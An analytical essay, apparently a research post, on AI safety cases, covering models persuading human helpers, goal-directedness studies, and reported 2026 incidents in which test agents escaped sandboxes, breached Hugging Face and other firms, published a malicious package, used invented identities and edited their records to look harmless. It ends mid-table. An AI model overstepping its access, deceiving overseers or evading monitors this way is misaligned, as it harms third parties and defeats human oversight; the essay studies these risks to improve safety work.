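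The fading of persuasive effects is an obstacle for a model that wants to shift an election months away, but not for one that needs an approval this afternoon. A model that needs a lasting helper is somewhere in between, since the person's loyalty might fade, but the model could keep talking to them. Hackenburg and colleagues say that researchers have not yet established whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or make it grow.

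A second reply is that people report strange requests, and this one is stronger. Suppose a model approaches one person after another. Each has a chance *c* of doing what it asks and a chance *r* of making a report that leads somebody to stop it. Otherwise they ignore the request and the model tries someone else. If it never runs out of people to ask, then:

P(someone helps before the model is stopped) = c / (c + r)

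If 1% of the people a model approaches would help it and 10% would make an effective report, the model succeeds about 9% of the time, however many people it can reach. If nobody reported anything, it would have a 63% chance of success after approaching 100 people (1 − 0.99^100) and would almost certainly succeed eventually. If staff act on only one report in ten, the rate of effective reports (*r*) falls to 1% and the model's chance rises to 50%. The developer is therefore relying partly on people to report the model and on the company to respond, which makes this a control argument.

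People sometimes refuse what a model asks of them. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that a software maintainer rejected malicious code from an agent that had invented identities to press for the code's approval. But a refusal alone doesn't stop a model from asking someone else.

A third reply is that somebody would notice large-scale manipulation. The developer can usually read what its model writes to users, and a campaign aimed at millions of people would leave millions of records. This is a good reason to doubt that a model could secretly turn public opinion. It is less reassuring if the model needs to manipulate only one person, because a request to a colleague to approve some access may look like ordinary work.

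### Users and companions

Researchers who study persuasion often say that the hard part is getting people to talk to the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues think the conditions in their experiments, where the median conversation lasted 14 minutes, would be hard to reproduce with people who aren't paid to participate. That limits a political campaign much more than it limits a popular chatbot, which hundreds of millions of people already use every week. If one user in a million would make a sacrifice to help a model, there would be about 100 such people among 100 million users.

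The model would still have to find users willing to help. Each conversation is usually separate, so one instance may not have access to information from another's conversations. Many instances would have to make similar requests independently, or coordinate without the developer noticing. With so many users, at least one is likely to be willing, but the developer also has many chances to detect the requests.

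A model could be more persuasive to people who rely on it emotionally than to the participants in these experiments, whose persuaders were strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues note that existing relationships can make messages unusually effective. They raise this as a possible advantage for human persuaders, but it could also help an AI companion that someone has talked to every night for a year. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 150,000 of every 100 million, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it.

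Attachment probably makes people more willing to help and less willing to report. In the formula above, if 5% of attached users would help and 1% would make an effective report, the model would succeed about 83% of the time. Those percentages are guesses, and none of the experiments described here measured them. The closest real event was in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and so many users protested that the company restored the older model for paying subscribers within days. The protest got a company to keep a model running, but it doesn't show that attached users would commit crimes for a model, because the protesters acted openly and legally and gave up little.

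A developer could measure some of this safely. Many companies already send their staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks. Similarly, a company could have an agent ask employees for approvals it should not have, with managers ready to cancel any approvals the employees grant. The employees tested would be those whose approval a misaligned model would need, and the test would measure how often they comply and how often they report the request. It would cover only single actions, not lasting recruitment.

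## Pursuing a goal consistently: ability or disposition

A model that recruits a human helper has to keep working towards the same end for months, or the help is wasted. Pursuing one goal consistently seemed essential to five of Anthropic's eight pathways, more than any other ability except stealth. But this consistency may be a disposition rather than an ability. A model might fail to pursue a harmful goal consistently because it can't, or because it has no such goal.

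If pursuing a goal consistently is an ability, a developer's safety case can use its absence in an inability argument, though models will probably acquire it as they get better at long tasks. If it is a disposition, its absence is evidence about the model's character, which may not change as the model becomes more skilled. But a new prompt, an unfamiliar situation or more training could change the disposition within a day, and tests of the model's skills would not predict the change.

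### The case for ability

To pursue any goal through a long task, a model has to remember its aim after hours of detailed work, notice when it has drifted, ignore distractions, and abandon a failing method without abandoning the aim. A model that can't do this with a harmless instruction probably couldn't do it with a harmful one.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure this separately from general skill. They define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and calculate it as:

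goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

Suppose the task is to build a tall tower from blocks. Random choices would give a tower of 15 cm, and the model is skilled enough to build one of 17 cm. If it builds one of 16 cm, it scores 0.5. A less skilled model would score 1 if it built the tallest tower it could.

The researchers tested eight models in spring 2025, in a simulated world with three to five blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower using an inaccurate measuring tool, but it could measure each block as often as it liked. In another task, it had to build two towers of similar height while some of its actions went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages interrupted it. The researchers also tested each part of a task separately, to estimate how well the model could have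 done.

Most models did not fully use their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, reasoned that it should probably measure them again, and then started building without doing so. The larger tasks were also longer, but their length did not explain the decline.

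A low score means that the model did not fully use skills it had, because the formula already accounts for its skill at each part. This could still reflect an inability, since combining skills may be an ability in itself. The researchers' experiment with prompts suggests that both ability and effort matter. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it still performed far below the level its separate skills should have allowed.

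Everitt and colleagues also point out that developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early may therefore be consistently pursuing a goal other than the one in its prompt. The experiment measured only goals that the researchers assigned, so it can't show whether this is the case. The models it tested are also old. A model that can complete software projects lasting several days has to keep to an assigned goal for much longer than these tasks required.

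### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied the errors that models make when they attempt the same task many times. If a model makes the same error every time, the researchers call this bias. If its errors differ from one attempt to the next, they call this variance. They then calculate how much of the error comes from variance:

error = bias² + variance

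error-incoherence = variance / error

For example, suppose the right answer is 0, and a model's answers average 3 with a standard deviation of 4. Its error is 25, the sum of a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 16, so its error-incoherence is 16/25, or 64%. We would expect the error to be mostly bias if a model consistently pursues the wrong goal, and mostly variance if it is what the researchers would call a hot mess.

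The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the open-weight Qwen3 family on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more of its error came from variance. Longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent than shorter ones, though about as accurate, so the fact that harder questions take longer does not fully explain the pattern.

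Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were no more coherent, and possibly less, though the data were noisy. The researchers also trained models of different sizes to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

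Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but are less likely to consistently pursue a misaligned goal. A developer could take this as support for an inability argument, and even as a reason to expect the inability to last.

That would be a mistake, because error-incoherence measures the share of error that comes from variance, not the amount of variance. Suppose a better model's answers average 1 with a standard deviation of 2. Its error is 5, compared with 25 for the earlier model, and its answers vary half as much, but its error-incoherence has risen from 64% to 80%. A model can therefore become much more reliable at carrying out a plan while becoming more "incoherent" by this measure.

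A model can also reduce its variance by combining several attempts. Averaging 16 answers from the better model would cut its variance from 4 to 0.25 and its error-incoherence to 20%. Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern when they averaged real answers. They note, however, that an agent acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again. Such an agent, or a group of its copies, could still compare several plans before acting.

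The measure could also count a deliberate strategy as noise. If a model secretly sabotages one experiment in fifty and does the rest properly, its failures will look inconsistent even though they all serve one goal. Hägele and colleagues did not try to detect hidden goals. They also believed that their tasks rewarded the right behaviour, and they worry that where training rewards the wrong thing, consistent errors would come to dominate as models improve.

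### The case for disposition

In real use, models can pursue assigned goals too persistently. When Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests, Anthropic found that they never stopped trying to solve the assigned exercise. When Anthropic altered the record of one incident to include stronger signs that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked them, while acknowledging that real harm had become more likely. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes these incidents partly to a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task".

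There is much less evidence that models have stable goals of their own. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6's lapses were "well explained by the simple goal of completing assigned tasks". In this respect, the model resembles a barrister who skilfully pursues her client's goal for two years and then argues the opposite side for her next client.

Anthropic has also found it hard to give models a stable harmful goal on purpose. One deliberately misaligned model behaved badly in some settings but not others, with no clear common aim. Models trained to lie about certain subjects usually admitted lying when pressed. Researchers had to use heavy-handed training to give one model a consistent hidden objective, then train it intensively again to stop it from readily confessing.

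Anthropic takes this as some evidence that small changes to its normal training would not produce a model with a consistent hidden goal. The same result counts against an inability argument, because if further training could make the model keep its objective secret, the model was probably already capable of doing so and lacked only the disposition. Most of these models were weaker than Opus 4.6, so newer ones may need less training.

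A model can also pick up a goal from its context. An outside partner had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview continue AI research whose earlier steps contained small acts of sabotage. Anthropic reports that the model was more than twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue the sabotage. The setup was artificial, but the result shows how a model might adopt a harmful goal that it would not have chosen at the start.

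However, some kinds of consistency seem to require an ability that models lacked. To avoid detection, a misaligned model might act on its goal in only one of every thousand conversations. Each copy would have to decide whether to act without knowing what the others had done. Anthropic tested this by asking models to perform a harmless action at a specified low rate. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 could do this when the prompt contained an obvious source of random numbers or explained how to generate them. In more realistic settings without such help, every model tested stopped performing the action altogether. The models had been told what rate to aim for, so a missing disposition probably doesn't explain the failure.

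Whether pursuing a goal consistently is an ability or a disposition may depend on what we mean by consistency. Keeping to an assigned aim throughout a task is an ability, and current models have it to a considerable degree. Coordinating secretly across separate conversations is also an ability, but the models of early 2026 are much weaker at it. Having a harmful aim and bringing it to many different tasks is a disposition.

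### Anthropic's types of misalignment

Anthropic has gradually separated some of these questions in its definitions. In April 2026, it contrasted coherent misalignment with context-dependent misalignment. A coherently misaligned model behaves like a single agent whose broadly consistent bad aims influence most of what it does. A model with context-dependent misalignment behaves more like a collection of agents, at least one of them misaligned, that appear in different situations. Anthropic placed both on one scale, based roughly on the share of possible inputs that would trigger misaligned reasoning.

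The August 2026 report distinguishes between what the misalignment is aimed at and how widely it occurs. As thezvi summarises it, misalignment is coherent if it serves some goal or set of preferences, and pervasive if it occurs across a broad range of inputs. This gives four combinations:

| | Pervasive | Context-dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent | The model pursues one harmful aim in most of its work | The model pursues a harmful aim only in certain situations, such as when it tests its successor |
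| Incoherent | The model misbehaves often, with no common aim | The model occasionally misbehaves in odd ways that serve no aim |

The distinction is useful because a model can pursue a goal effectively in some situations without having that goal in all of them. A developer who shows that a model has no general goal has therefore not ruled out the top right-hand box.

Anthropic argues that misalignment is more dangerous when it is active in more situations. Widespread misalignment is more likely to be active when the model gets its best chance to do harm, and it lets the model combine many small actions into a larger plan. Training is also more likely to have penalised its obvious forms, so what survives may be better hidden, but testers have more chances to find it. If misalignment is instead rare, and different copies fail independently, a company can use some copies to check others.

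This argument depends on what triggers the misalignment. Suppose that five of a model's 1,000 tasks would allow it to do lasting harm. If the model is misaligned in a random 1% of tasks, the chance that these include any of the five is about 5% (1 − 0.99^5). But if the opportunity to do harm triggers the misalignment, the model is misaligned in only 0.5% of its tasks and still acts on all five opportunities.

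thezvi makes this objection, suggesting that the relevant context might be that the model has "the leverage to gain a lot" from misbehaving. Anthropic accepts that good opportunities and harmful tendencies may be correlated. The narrowness of a model's misalignment is therefore reassuring only if the developer has some reason to think that the narrow set of situations is a harmless one.

Narrow misalignment may also spread. *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, warns that companies may give models more ways to retain information while in use, such as lasting memory and continual learning. An agent that adopts a harmful aim in one unusual conversation could write it into its notes. When it read the notes the next day, the aim would look much like an instruction from its user. The agent's skill at following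 assigned goals would then help it pursue this aim, even though nobody had assigned it.

### Whether hard tasks require stable goals

*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes of training*, a long post from 2024, argues that AI systems will become goal-directed because hard work requires it. The post concerns AI that can do new science on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer. Its argument about goals has four main steps:

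1. People can specify such a task only by its outcome, because nobody knows in advance what actions it will take.
2. The work will bring new and varied obstacles, so the AI can't rely on memorised solutions.
3. It must therefore work out new strategies by judging which actions lead to the outcome, and will behave as though it robustly pursues that outcome.
4. Training that rewards outward behaviour does not determine exactly which outcome the AI will pursue, so it will probably end up with goals that nobody intended.

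The first two steps seem right for a project that one AI system carries out alone. They are less convincing if people divide the project into short tasks, because they can then keep track of the overall goal so that no single model has to. But companies have strong reasons to give models longer and less closely supervised work, so this exception may not last.

The third step is a good argument that consistency is partly an ability, because a system that gave up its aim at every unexpected obstacle could not finish a project lasting years. Hägele and colleagues reply that it is very hard to make a system act as an optimiser of one fixed objective, and that we should not expect this without considerable effort. But developers are making that effort, because customers want models that finish long jobs. A developer can't plausibly claim that its model can run a research programme alone but can't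 keep to a goal.

The weakest point is the move to the fourth step. A model that pursues the outcome of each task need not pursue one outcome across all tasks, as the barrister example shows. The post replies that many different goals would have produced the same behaviour in training, so we shouldn't expect the model to have the one we wanted. This is a good reason not to infer a model's goal from its good behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) similarly warns that success becomes a weaker sign of alignment as models improve, because behaving well may be useful to a misaligned model. But it also describes the evidence for deliberate scheming as limited and often anecdotal.

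The goal of completing whatever task it is assigned would also fit a model's behaviour in training, and it best fits what Anthropic reported about Opus 4.6. The post therefore makes a stronger case that capable models will be able to pursue goals than that they will have harmful ones. It also includes a caveat that it probably contains mistakes, which could plausibly change its conclusions dramatically.

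### A test to tell them apart

A developer could investigate the question by comparing how long a model keeps pursuing assigned and unassigned goals. For the assigned goal, testers would give the model a harmless aim once, at the start of its work, such as always choosing the option that uses less electricity. They would then vary the length of the work from an hour to several weeks, change the subject, add distractions, and have the model continue from its own notes in new conversations.

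For unassigned goals, they would look for preferences that the model shows without any instruction, such as a tendency to cheat on difficult tests or to prolong its own work. They would then see whether these preferences survive the same changes. In both cases, they could measure:

persistence = (a − b) / (c − b)

Here *c* is how often the model acts on the goal in a short, simple task, *a* is how often it does so after the change, and *b* is how often it would do so by chance. If a model chooses the lower-energy option 90% of the time at first and 70% after a week, and would choose it 50% of the time by chance, its persistence is 0.5.

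The testers should include a third group of harmless goals that they instil through training and never mention in the prompt. A model may lose track of an instruction from a week ago, but a tendency trained into its weights does not depend on recalling the prompt. Without this group, testers might underestimate how long a goal that nobody assigned could last.

| Assigned goals | Unassigned goals | Likely explanation | What it means for a safety case |
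|---|---|---|---|
| Fade | Fade | The model lacks the ability | The developer can use an inability argument until the model or its memory tools improve |
| Persist | Fade or never appear | The model has the ability but no stable goal of its own | The developer has to argue from disposition, and control what could give the model a harmful goal |
| Persist | Persist | The model has the ability and some goals of its own | The developer has to find out what the goals are, or rely on safeguards |
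| Fade | Persist | Training has built in the goals, or the model isn't trying to follow instructions | Failure at assigned goals is no evidence of inability |

Current models seem closest to the second row. If so, a developer should not list consistent goal pursuit among the abilities its model lacks. It could still argue that the model has no dangerous goal, but this would be a trustworthiness argument and would need different evidence, which is hard to get. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cautions that researchers can't yet use experiments to fully explain why misaligned behaviour emerges or to confidently prevent it.

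The test also can't distinguish a model that has no goals of its own from one that hides them well, so the second row depends on the separate claim that the model is bad at hiding its aims. The results for assigned goals are more trustworthy, because testers can measure them during ordinary useful work, where training makes sandbagging less likely. A developer would need to repeat the whole test after any change to the model's training, standing instructions or memory, even if its scores on capability tests stayed the same.

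## Harm from attempts that fail or only partly succeed

The missing abilities described in the previous sections are all reasons to expect an attempt at catastrophe to fail. But a model that loses track of a harmful goal halfway through a plan may already have done damage. To argue that the model is safe, a developer also has to show that a failed attempt would do little harm.

An agent can damage systems or leak private data while pursuing a goal it never achieves. If this happens during training, training may reward the behaviour and make it more common in later models. Victims can also react dangerously, for instance by blaming a foreign government. Some harm, such as that caused by the faulty CrowdStrike update, isn't part of any plan. A model that is unreliable on long projects could therefore still cause harm through a single act, such as deleting a database.

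Several incidents in 2026 give some idea of the harm such failures can do, though none came close to a catastrophe under the thresholds described earlier.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It wanted the agents to work separately and without internet access, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found ways to get online and to communicate through a message board. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face to look for something that would help them pass the test. Most of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board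 and about 700 joined the attack.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and some other private data, and collected credentials for several of the company's systems. At OpenAI, their heavy use of one internal service caused an outage on 4 July, and they later gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI says in its technical report that it had to disable 311 repositories and rebuild a cluster, and that models had created 22 administrator accounts. The company paused part of the training of its newest models, and in late August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold.

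The agents' attack on Hugging Face could not have improved their scores. They had already worked out the answers to their tasks, but they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had found the answers. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

The incident also shows how a minor violation can affect later training. Agents first left messages for one another during training runs in May. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during one run that contributed to the research model, and that training then reinforced it. Staff cleared the message board in early July, but agents that had trained while it existed built a new one within days. OpenAI says only that this training may have contributed to the attack. If it did, the behaviour passed from one stage to the next without any person or model planning it.

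Failed attempts can also leave behind resources that later attempts can use. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found key material and code from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, after a security alert about something else. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then. The confusion lasted only a few days, but it could have been much more dangerous if the victim had been a power company during an international crisis and officials had needed to choose a response before anyone knew that the attack came from a test gone wrong.

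David Rein's estimate that Anthropic would catch a misaligned model within days or weeks would have been fairly accurate for OpenAI too, where less than two weeks passed between the new message board and the alert. But the agents did most of their damage to Hugging Face in three days.

### Incidents involving Claude and Gemini

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. It found three of the four incidents mentioned earlier and disclosed them on 30 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the damage.

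In the first, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic later added that the model had deleted records.

In the second case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. The model had no information about the company when it published the package. A badly aimed attack can harm people whom neither the model's plan nor its testers had accounted for.

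In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the company as real. This may have been luck, because when Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually carried on.

The first scan missed some transcripts. In August, while assembling material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems in January. This discovery prompted the wider search of 481 million transcripts. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed anything.

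*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports a similar case, in which Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May during a test run by Irregular, the firm that had also built the tests in Anthropic's incidents. Again, a fictional company shared its name with a real one, and internet access was on by mistake. Gemini stopped once it identified the companies as real. Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September.

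AISI had its own incident between 25 and 28 July, when it ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. Unlike the companies, it had deliberately given the agents internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs that used Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious case, mentioned earlier, the model used invented identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project. When someone challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

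AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and it stopped the tests within an hour of the alert. But it wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success "was narrow" and depended on people being vigilant. One attempt failed because a careful maintainer read the code and refused it. A less careful maintainer might have accepted it, so a developer could not fairly count that failure as evidence of the model's inability.

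Other incidents were smaller. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions a pre-release OpenAI model that left its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Clark's *Import AI 472* (2026) describes 18,000 posts on a German message board by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's.

Most of these agents ran without the safeguards that customers' models have. OpenAI later found that its normal ChatGPT setup could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test. That is reassuring about ordinary customers' use, but less so about testing, because AI companies and their testers switch safeguards off to measure what a model can do.

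### Assigned tasks and the models' own aims

In all the main incidents, the agents seem to have been trying to complete the tasks people had given them. Anthropic concluded this about its four cases, and AISI reached a similar view of its own. The Hugging Face case is slightly more complicated because some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials for the group. Even so, the group's main projects were all ways to pass the benchmark.

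We therefore can't infer from these incidents how far a model would get if it were trying to cause a catastrophe. Agents with administrator access to Hugging Face's systems could probably have done far more damage if they had been trying to. An agent working on an assigned task also has no obvious reason to continue once the task is over. The attack on Hugging Face wound down on 12 July after many of the agents' runs ended, whereas a model with a lasting aim of its own might have tried to keep its run going. But a model can cause this kind of harm without having a stable goal, so a developer can't rule it out by showing that its model has none.

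Anthropic now thinks that the models in its incidents were reckless and that their reasoning was biased towards whatever conclusion would let them continue. In July, it had said that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment. Many of the agents wrote that they were in a simulation, which can make the incidents look like mistakes. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulated versions of the AISI challenge. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

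Failure at the assigned task was also one of the causes. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Opus 4.7 and Anthropic's research model looked on the internet after they had trouble reaching their simulated targets. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe there was no solution within the rules. Failure is only part of the explanation, since agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed.

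A persistent model that can't complete its assigned task may try something more harmful. This is a problem for inability arguments, which treat a model's failures as reassuring. The danger is probably greatest when a model is skilled at breaking into computers and bad at recognising that a task is impossible.

### Many weak attempts

A small chance of success can still matter if a model makes enough attempts. Suppose a company runs a model a million times, one run in 100,000 turns into a harmful attempt, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success. We would expect ten attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is:

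1 − (1 − 0.00001 × 0.01)^1,000,000 ≈ 10%

With ten million runs, the chance of at least one success is about 63%. The model would still fail at 99% of its attempts, so a developer who tested it on a few dozen would probably see no successes.

The share of runs that turn harmful depends heavily on the setting. Anthropic's first scan found six such runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Its widest scan found seven runs this serious among 481 million, or about one in 69 million. At AISI, about one in five runs with Mythos 5 turned harmful. The highest of these rates is more than ten million times the lowest, so a developer would learn very little from an average over all use. The developer has to do the calculation separately for risky settings, even if they make up a tiny part of the total.

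Then there is the harm from the attempts that fail. If *N* is the number of runs, *q* the share that turn harmful, *s* the chance that an attempt succeeds, *C* the harm from a success and *F* the average harm from a failure, then:

expected harm = N × q × (s × C + (1 − s) × F)

Tests of inability mostly measure *s*. Suppose a success would cost $1 billion and an average failure $20 million. With the numbers above, successes add $100 million to the expected harm, and failures add about $198 million, nearly twice as much.

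A safety case about catastrophe might reasonably ignore failures that cost $20 million each, but if $20 million is only the average, a few failures could be far worse. If one failure in 100 accidentally crossed the threshold for catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would rise from about 10% to 18%. Better tests of the model's ability to carry out its plans would not reveal this risk, because those outcomes would not be part of any plan.

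The calculation also assumes that each attempt is independent, but the attempts at OpenAI were not. METR found that the agents together reached milestones they could not have reached alone, partly because some took risks with their own tasks to get information for the others. If attempts can build on one another, an estimate based on a single agent's 1% success rate could be far too low for ten agents.

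### Failed attempts as warnings

*The bullseye framework*, an essay arguing that AI doom is unlikely, takes a more optimistic view of failures. It calls a model that wants to take over the world but can't a "warning shot", and predicts two benefits if such a model attacks and loses. People would learn about the plan it tried and watch AI systems more closely, which would make the next attempt harder. They would also put more money and effort into safety, and have better data on how it fails, so the next model would be less likely to want to attack.

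According to the essay, a misaligned AI might also attack early, while its chances are still poor, because a stronger AI with different aims may arrive first if it waits until it is strong enough.

If people notice failures and act on them, the effect could be large. For example, a model might otherwise make ten attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, but a failure might lead people to stop all further attempts.

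| Share of failures that lead to a complete stop | Chance that any attempt succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 9.6% |
| 10% | 6.3% |
| 50% | 2.0% |
| All | 1.0% |

The events of 2026 support this argument up to a point. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July and called the attack a "warning shot". Anthropic began its own search two days later and by the next day had found three break-ins that had gone unnoticed, the earliest from April. Without the Hugging Face attack, perhaps nobody would have looked for them.

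The companies and AISI also changed how they work. OpenAI now requires monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Anthropic announced changes to its security and alignment work on 31 August, and AISI (2026) has improved the isolation and monitoring of its tests.

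There is some evidence that the models have improved too. In a simulation based on the malicious package incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A model that does this in almost a third of runs is still dangerous, and Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts what the models would do in reality.

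However, people at OpenAI had missed or underestimated several earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the message board and the internet. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an evaluation in which agents were using the message board and probing the internal network. OpenAI reports that on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. After the outage on 4 July, the company found that agents had gained administrator access. It fixed the flaws it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. The next day, the agents had a new message board and internet access. In the table's terms, the first few failures did not lead to a complete stop.

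Failures can't serve as warnings if nobody hears about them. Anthropic took about seven months to discover the January incident. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) criticises Google for keeping its incidents quiet for months. Irregular says it notified the AI companies in late July, so Google may have known for less time than that. But Google confirmed the incidents only after The Wall Street Journal reported them.

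A warning can also make people less willing to run the tests that produced it. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic paused some external security tests after the AISI incident. The model in the headline is Mythos 5.1. Pausing unsafe tests is sensible, but AISI had caught its incident within days, and without such tests outsiders have fewer chances to find the next problem before a release.

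Governments have moved more slowly than the companies. In September, IAPP reported that Senators Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune were negotiating an AI safety bill that might be introduced within a week. Semafor describes rival proposals, including Senator Bernie Sanders's plan to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. The incidents got politicians' attention, but proposals alone don't make another attempt harder.

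It is also unclear how much these warnings would help against a model with hidden aims. Most of the fixes concern agents that cheat, persist too long at impossible tasks or trust one another's instructions. Stronger isolation and monitoring should help against any model, but when Anthropic tried some of its new monitors on the old incidents, they missed the one involving Mythos 5 because they accepted the model's reasoning that it was in a simulation. A model deliberately trying to mislead a monitor might be even harder to catch.

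Failed attempts may not come from the models we most need to be warned about. A misaligned model that knows it will probably fail has a reason to wait, as *The bullseye framework* acknowledges. Early attempts would then come mainly from models that judge their chances badly. METR's finding that Anthropic's models could barely tell workable strategies from unworkable ones suggests that models in early 2026 judged their chances badly. As models get better at this, they may make fewer failed attempts, giving people fewer warnings.

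A developer who relies on warnings from failed attempts is no longer making a pure inability argument, and those warnings can't reduce the risk from the first attempt. That risk is only 1% in the table, but if a more capable model had a 30% chance of succeeding at its first attempt, the risk would still be 30% even if the developer responded perfectly to failure.

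## How well the required capabilities are known

None of the incidents of 2026 came close to a catastrophe, so developers still have no example of one to study. The first premise of their inability arguments, that a catastrophe would require certain abilities, is therefore mostly a judgement. Developers have many test results about what their models can do, but they have to imagine what a misaligned model would need, because they have nothing like the decades of crashes that aircraft engineers can study to learn what brings planes down.

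*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. The review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal report as evidence. If a catastrophe requires less capability than Anthropic thinks, this conclusion loses much of its support.

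### Whether the list of pathways is complete

Anthropic's list of pathways has changed several times. Bowman described nine "representative" pathways in the October 2025 pilot, including one about leaks that later lists omit. Anthropic listed eight in February 2026, six plus a heading for "other pathways" in April, and eight again in August. Some of these changes may only reflect regrouping, but they show that the list depends on Anthropic's choices.

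In February, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe "the space of such risks is deeply understood". It claimed only that its eight pathways, together with others that involve similar risk factors and respond to similar safeguards, cover the vast majority of the relevant risk. In August, Anthropic gave its argument a more confident heading, "Claim 7: Threat modeling is sufficient".

thezvi rejects Claim 7. He thinks the list is useful and necessary, but that dealing with eight dangers proves little about the ones nobody listed. He compares the problem to a held-out test set, which in machine learning is a set of examples that developers keep out of training so they can check whether a model copes with new cases. Anthropic designed its arguments and safeguards with these eight pathways in mind, so its success with them doesn't show how well it would cope with a ninth.

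Suppose the risk of catastrophe before any safeguards is 10%, with nine percentage points from listed pathways and one from unlisted pathways. The developer then cuts the listed risk to a hundredth of its original size, or 0.09%. If none of that work reduces the unlisted risk, the total risk is 1.09%, and over nine-tenths of it comes from unlisted pathways. If the same work also cuts the unlisted risk to a tenth, the total is 0.19%. Whether a list that covers 90% of the original risk is good enough therefore depends on whether the safeguards also work against unlisted pathways. In its February wording, Anthropic assumes that they mostly do.

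*Clear, Compelling Arguments* makes a related criticism from safety engineering, that AI developers tend to present a system as safe because they can't find anything wrong with it at release. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, not just because test planes don't crash. Engineers in such industries look for hazards from the start of development until they retire the system. OpenAI's agents began leaving one another messages during training, so a search for hazards that began just before release would have started too late.

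### Which incidents the pathways would have predicted

The 2026 incidents are a rough test of Anthropic's list of eight pathways, because Anthropic published it in February, before most of the incidents came to light.

| Incident | Closest pathway | What doesn't fit |
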